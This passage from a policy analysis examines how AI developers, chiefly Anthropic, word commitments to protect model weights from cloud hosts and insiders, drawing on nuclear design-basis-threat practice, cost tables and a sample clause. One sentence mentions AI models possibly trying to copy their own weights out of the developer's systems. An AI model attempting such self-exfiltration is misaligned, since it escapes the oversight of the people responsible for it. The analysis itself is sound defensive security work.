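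The reasoning has some gaps. A company prepared to steal a model might also hide the copy from its regulator. The rules would do less to restrain a technician who stole the weights to sell them. Even if the company is honest, its servers give a foreign spy one more place to steal the model from. Anthropic doesn't define "credible," and the exemption has no effect until such a regime exists.

Anthropic's 2025 promise excluded sophisticated insiders. In Version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that, for AI that accelerates research, even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, up to the chief executive, should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This changes the old dispute over the word "insider", because counting a host's technicians as insiders would now bring them under the 2026 recommendation, when it had put them outside the 2025 promise. The exemption for companies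 under a shared regime might then exclude their employer again.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The latest text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the exemption's wording. The four revisions mainly changed the danger thresholds and the rules for publishing and reviewing risk assessments, and none of them defined "insider." Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

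### What the Risk Reports add

Since February 2026, Anthropic has described its actual security in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These descriptions are weaker than promises because, under the policy, Anthropic can depart from them if it tracks and reports significant changes.

In its first Risk Report, Anthropic said it had designed its program to protect weights against most non-state attackers, including "corporate espionage actors." It again excluded sophisticated insiders, defining them as insiders with access to the systems that process weights, the wording Karnofsky had been unable to explain three months earlier. The definition did not mention partners' staff, and the next update had not clarified the ambiguity.

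Anthropic's stated reason for excluding sophisticated insiders changed. In May 2025 it had said that the danger did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it said that stopping them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved," which is an admission that it didn't have the protection. Both reasons may be true, but the second is more useful to a reader who disagrees with Anthropic about the danger.

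Anthropic listed ten notable controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive networks, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and a requirement that only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing the weights. Anthropic also uses the cloud's built-in policy enforcement tools to block copying of weights to storage outside its own boundary.

These controls should be quite effective against outside hackers and Anthropic's own employees, but they seem much less effective against a host. The approval rule doesn't stop someone who reads the memory of a running machine, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone who can connect equipment inside the building. If the cloud company operates the tool that blocks copying, it may be able to switch the tool off. The six kinds of attack Anthropic analyzes include physical attacks and compromised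 cloud infrastructure, and Anthropic withheld some details for safety reasons, so it may have undisclosed defenses against hosts. But Habryka has no reason to withdraw his argument based on the published list.

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), from August, again leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. It also treats weight security as one of the barriers against misbehavior by Anthropic's own models, which might try to copy themselves out of its systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, identifies the models' growing hacking ability as the biggest cause of changes throughout the report, including its appendix on weight security.

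That ability weakens one of the reasons Anthropic gave in May 2025. The company had argued that a few thieves would hardly affect the danger from a model that helps amateurs make weapons, because most of that danger comes from large numbers of users. But a single capable group that stole a model very good at hacking could do serious damage without sharing it.

The other kind of model the 2025 policy covered has also become more relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

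At a similar threshold, Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required at least a security standard that protects against theft by states. Under the current policy, Anthropic recommends about the same level of protection to the whole industry, and itself promises to carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and publish the results. The industry recommendations also include the exemption for companies under a shared safety regime. Until such a regime exists, Anthropic recommends treating a capable cloud company as a possible thief.

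## Ways to write a commitment that covers partners

A developer that treats its cloud company as a possible thief still has to say so in words that customers and regulators can hold it to. Readers of Anthropic's 2025 promise could not agree on whether it covered theft by Amazon. There are four main ways to write such a promise:

| Approach | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Capability and access | "Nobody who controls the host machines can copy the weights with ten skilled people and $1 million." |
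| Likely attackers | "We protect the weights from groups that we judge likely to try to steal them." |
| Broad scope, ranked work | "We are building defenses against anyone with that capability and access, starting with those who have the most to gain. This is what we have finished." |
| Named exemptions | "We do not protect the weights from Amazon, which runs the machines, for the following reasons." |

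### Cost, checking and changes of motive

The capability wording costs the most, because the developer has to secure every host before it can truthfully publish the commitment. Some of that money may be wasted. Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown that American guesses about enemy missiles were far off: "We were building things that we didn't need to build." Ranking the work spreads the cost over several years. Promising to stop only likely attackers costs little at first, but the developer may have to add defenses later in a hurry. A named exemption needs no engineering, though it may embarrass the partner and worry customers.

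Outsiders can check the capability wording by hiring specialists to attempt the theft from inside a host's data center. They can check ranked work the same way, testing each defense once it is finished, and can dispute the ranking using contracts and published accounts. They can easily find an exemption, but the reasons for it may rest on private evidence. The likely-attackers wording is the hardest to check because it describes the developer's internal opinion.

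Suppose a friendly host launches a rival model and begins to want the weights. The capability wording stays as true as it was before. If the developer ranks its work, the host moves up the list. An exemption also stays true, but it becomes more dangerous for anyone relying on the developer, so it needs an expiry date or a review. The likely-attackers wording works worst. It covers the host as soon as the developer decides the host is a threat, and if no defense is ready, the promise becomes false that same day, which gives the developer a reason to keep treating the host as friendly.

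Ranked work therefore looks like the best general approach, with named exemptions for anything the developer can't yet stop. Nuclear regulators have long combined capability and intent in a similar way.

### How governments write a design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a protected site, such as a nuclear plant, must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has had such descriptions in its rules since 1979. IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how a government should draw one up. Officials first collect what intelligence agencies, police and plant operators know about possible attackers. They then work through five tasks:

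1. Screen out attackers who are not a relevant threat.
2. Group the rest into a few types and describe each type's numbers, weapons, skills and access.
3. Adjust those descriptions for policy reasons, such as cost or a wish to be cautious.
4. Tailor them to the particular site.
5. Consult the agencies and operators affected, and settle the final text.

Officials screen for capability first. They may drop an attacker who is too weak to cause unacceptable harm, but they must judge this without counting the site's existing defenses. Otherwise they might drop an attacker because a fence would stop him, and the operator might then take down the fence because no attacker left on the list required it. A developer could make the same mistake by leaving its host off the list because the host has good access controls, and later moving to a host with worse ones.

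Officials then consider motive. They may exclude a capable attacker who seems to have neither the motivation nor the intention to attack, but the IAEA urges caution when the attacker is highly capable. A government using this method could therefore leave out a friendly actor, but officials should ask how good their evidence of motive is, write down their reasons, and reconsider if new information undermines those reasons.

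The guide also warns against giving a hypothetical attacker the worst traits of every adversary. The traits must be ones that could really occur together. For example, a thief could have both a cloud technician's access and a spy agency's budget, because an agency could recruit the technician. This requirement partly answers the complaint that capability planning invents an unspecified enemy with every capability.

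In the third task, caution tends to raise the assumed strength of the attacker, and cost may lower it. The IAEA suggests that a government building a new site consider designing for a stronger attacker than it currently expects, since adding protection later can be expensive. As an example, the IAEA suggests reviewing the result every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after a serious incident anywhere, a change in the law or a change at the site.

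### Insiders, contractors and enemy states

The current American rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may attack in one group or several. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. It includes almost nothing about the attackers' motives apart from their willingness to die.

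The rule also assumes that the attackers have knowledgeable help from inside. The helper may only pass on information, or may disable alarms and join the fighting. The rule lists "an internal threat" separately too. The IAEA defines insiders as people with authorized access to a site, its activities or its sensitive information, and gives contractors as an example, so a host's technician would probably qualify. In nuclear security, that is a reason to plan for what the technician could do, whereas in the argument over Anthropic's promise, calling the technician an insider meant the promise didn't cover them.

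In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), the NRC proposed looser rules on how plants meet the standard. One change is to audits of the programs that decide who may enter a plant unescorted. Plants would audit their own programs every three years instead of every two, and those of contractors and vendors every two years instead of every year. The contractors' interval would stay shorter because plants can observe contractors' work less easily than their own. By the same reasoning, a developer should inspect its host more often than its own offices.

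Another part of the proposal rewards plants for removing an attacker's means of doing harm. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules for reactors if it could show that the attackers in the design basis threat could not cause a serious release of radiation, even with no guards or operators present. Similarly, a developer would have less reason to vet a host's staff if the host could not read the weights even after opening up the machine.

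Some attackers are too strong for any plant operator. The IAEA tells governments to set a threshold of capability above which the state, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility. American rules also draw a line according to who the attacker is. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a company applying to build a reactor does not have to design it to withstand attacks by the country's enemies. The exemption is explicit but not perfectly clear, since a terrorist squad might fit both the design basis threat and the word "enemy."

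The public sees only general descriptions of the attackers, because the details would help someone planning an attack. The NRC checks plants on the public's behalf by staging mock attacks. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) says that these exercises began in 1991 and that the NRC increased them from one every eight years to one every three after the attacks of September 2001. By 2028 the plants will run the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. AI developers could similarly publish a broad description of the attacker and give inspectors the details, if their hosts agreed to let the inspectors in.

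A precise description of the attacker doesn't guarantee strong protection. The June proposal keeps the design basis threat, but it replaces "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" and drops the minimum of ten armed responders per plant. The NRC regards the two phrases as equivalent. It expects the whole proposal to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily it discounts future savings. Edwin Lyman, a critic quoted in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), thinks the aim is simply to save plant owners money. An AI developer that promises to be "highly protected" against a named attacker could likewise reduce its protection while still naming the same attacker, so it should also say what result would count as a failure.

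### The "funding basis threat"

The Energy Department, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons sites, writes its own design basis threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the 1999 version obsolete, but the department took 21 months to issue a new one, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004). The intelligence agencies finished their estimate of terrorist forces nine months late, and officials argued over how many attackers to assume and who would pay to stop them. In the meantime the sites added guards and vehicle checks, which cost each site $18,000 to nearly $200,000 a week, but the 1999 version remained the official standard.

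The May 2003 version assumed a larger group of terrorists than before, but at most sites the group was still smaller than the one in the intelligence estimate. Only sites and operations that handled complete weapons had to prepare for numbers near the low end of that estimate. Others prepared for about as many attackers as they had in the early 1980s. The department's security office argued that the estimate described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, while the office wanted to plan for a credible threat inside the United States over five. GAO was not persuaded that the weaker standard was safe at sites where terrorists might be able to assemble a crude bomb from the material on hand.

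Some officials called the document the "funding basis threat," meaning the largest threat the department could afford to defend against. An internal analysis suggested that budgets had also influenced the numbers in earlier versions.

The department was reasonable to consider cost, and the IAEA's method allows for it. But it adjusted its description of the attacker instead of admitting that it had accepted a risk. A guard commander reading the 2003 document would have learned how many attackers to expect, but not that the number depended partly on money. An AI developer makes much the same mistake if it leaves its host out of its threat model because defending against the host is too expensive. The developer should include the host and say that it lacks this defense.

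Two of the department's drafting mistakes are easy to repeat. It told sites to guard against chemical sabotage according to "industry standards," but GAO had found that no such standards existed. Anthropic's recommended exemption for companies under a credible safety regime has a similar gap. The department also declared the new threat effective immediately but scheduled much of the work for 2005 and 2006, so many sites concluded that the old standard applied until then. Most of them expected to need two to five years to comply. GAO reported in May 2004 that the department had agreed to reexamine some of its assumptions.

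### When protection against one host pays

Ranking the work requires some estimate of who will try. Suppose a developer keeps its weights with a single compute provider, and take Habryka's guess of a 6 percent chance of an attempt within a year. He was guessing about three companies together, so applying the whole figure to one is pessimistic. If the chance stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one attempt in five years is

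1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.27

The rest of the numbers are assumptions. An attempt has a 50 percent chance of success today, better hardware and monitoring would cut that to 10 percent, and a theft would cost $20 billion. The average saving each year is then

0.06 × (0.5 − 0.1) × $20 billion = $480 million

If the protection costs $200 million a year, it is clearly worth buying. Other estimates of the chance of an attempt give different answers:

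| Yearly chance of an attempt | At least one attempt in five years | Average yearly saving | Worth $200 million a year? | Loss at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3% | $48 million | No | $83 billion |
| 6% | 27% | $480 million | Yes | $8.3 billion |
| 20% | 67% | $1.6 billion | Yes | $2.5 billion |

If a theft would cause a $20 billion loss, the protection breaks even when the yearly chance of an attempt is 2.5 percent. One company's equal share of Habryka's 6 percent is just under that, at about 2 percent, so the protection would save only $160 million, less than it costs. But the same protection would also stop outsiders who had stolen the host's passwords. If they have a 1 percent chance of trying each year, with the same odds of success, stopping them saves another $80 million, and the total saving exceeds the cost. Better monitoring may also deter attempts, if it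 makes detection likely enough that theft is no longer profitable.

The five-year figures depend heavily on the assumption that the years are independent. If there is a 6 percent chance that the host's managers are willing to steal the model, and willing managers would do it in the first year, the chance of theft over five years is still 6 percent. If the model becomes more valuable every year, the five-year chance could be well above 27 percent.

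### When nobody can bound the loss

A $20 billion figure might be sensible for lost business, but nobody knows how large the losses would be if a stolen model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a theft has an 80 percent chance of costing $10 billion, a 16 percent chance of costing $100 billion, a 3.2 percent chance of costing $1 trillion and a 0.64 percent chance of costing $10 trillion. The pattern continues, with each loss ten times larger and one-fifth as likely as the one before. These four possibilities add $8 billion, $16 billion, $32 billion and $64 billion to the average loss. The average is $56 billion if the developer stops counting at $1 trillion, and $120 billion if it stops at $10 trillion. With a 0.6 percent chance of an attempt, the protection breaks even at an average loss of $83 billion, so the decision depends on whether the developer counts a $10 trillion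 disaster, which nobody has ever seen. If it counts ever-larger losses without end, the average has no limit, and any protection seems worth buying at any price.

A developer in this position can set a limit on the chance of theft instead of trying to price the loss. Say it will accept at most a 1 percent chance over five years that its host steals the weights, or about 0.2 percent a year. Dividing by the chance of an attempt gives the highest chance of success it can allow:

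| Yearly chance of an attempt | Highest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 33% |
| 6% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 1% |

Today's defenses fail half the time, which is not good enough even for the friendliest host, so the developer would have to buy the protection rejected in the $20 billion calculation. If the chance of an attempt is 6 percent, that protection isn't enough either, and the developer must use something stronger or keep the model elsewhere.

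This method still uses an estimate of intent but no longer multiplies it by an unknown loss. Somebody has to choose the 1 percent. For nuclear plants, the government decides how much risk is acceptable.

### A sample clause

A developer could combine broad scope with named exemptions in a clause like this one, with its own figures in place of these:

> 1. The developer will prevent theft of its covered models' weights by anyone outside its own staff who uses up to ten experienced professionals, six months and $1 million.
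> 2. These outsiders include the managers and staff of every compute provider, and anyone using their access. The developer assumes that they can enter the building, open a running machine and use the provider's administrator rights, with or without permission.
> 3. The developer does not promise to stop its own authorized employees, a government that orders a provider to act, or Provider A if it misuses the secret keys of chips that it designs, because it has no reliable defense against them. It therefore keeps its most dangerous models off Provider A's machines.
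> 4. Outside specialists with the resources and access described above will test each provider every year. If they get the weights out, the developer has not met this commitment. It will publish the result, and will place no covered model with a provider that has not passed.
> 5. The developer will review this clause every year. It will also review it within 30 days if a provider launches a competing model, changes owner, gives notice to end the contract or gains a new kind of access, if the law changes what a government can order, if a covered model becomes significantly more dangerous, or if anyone demonstrates a way around a defense. It will send no new weights to the affected providers until it publishes the outcome.

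The first two items don't mention motive or use the word "insider." The review covers incentives, mostly through events that outsiders can see. New hardware can't be installed within the review's 30 days, so the clause stops new weights from going to the provider in the meantime. The clause can't protect weights that a host has already copied.

This promise would cover the team Habryka imagined, working with an executive's approval, unless the team used the chip keys or exceeded the limits on people, time and money. A large cloud company could certainly exceed those limits. The developer could raise them, but would then need better defenses and more expensive tests.

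The most serious objection to such a clause is that the developer writes its own exclusions. It could exempt every host it found hard to defend against, leaving a promise that was accurate but nearly worthless. The Energy Department's experience suggests that budget pressure would encourage this. Nuclear exemptions are safer in principle because the state takes over where the operator's duty ends, though that can fail too. The Energy Department relied on other agencies to stop an aircraft attack, even though some of its sites were so close to airports that they might get little warning. If an AI developer exempts its cloud company, no agency is responsible for guarding the weights in the developer's place.

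Publishing the exclusions helps a little, since customers can refuse to deal with a developer that has too many, but a firm minimum would have to be set by someone outside the company. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI. They expect government-enforced standards, with inspections and government-run break-in tests, to give the most security and put the heaviest burden on companies. An industry certification scheme would be less burdensome, but it might set weaker requirements to attract members. If developers regulate themselves, Mitch and colleagues expect standards to vary between companies, and nothing would stop a developer from adding its next host to its exclusions.
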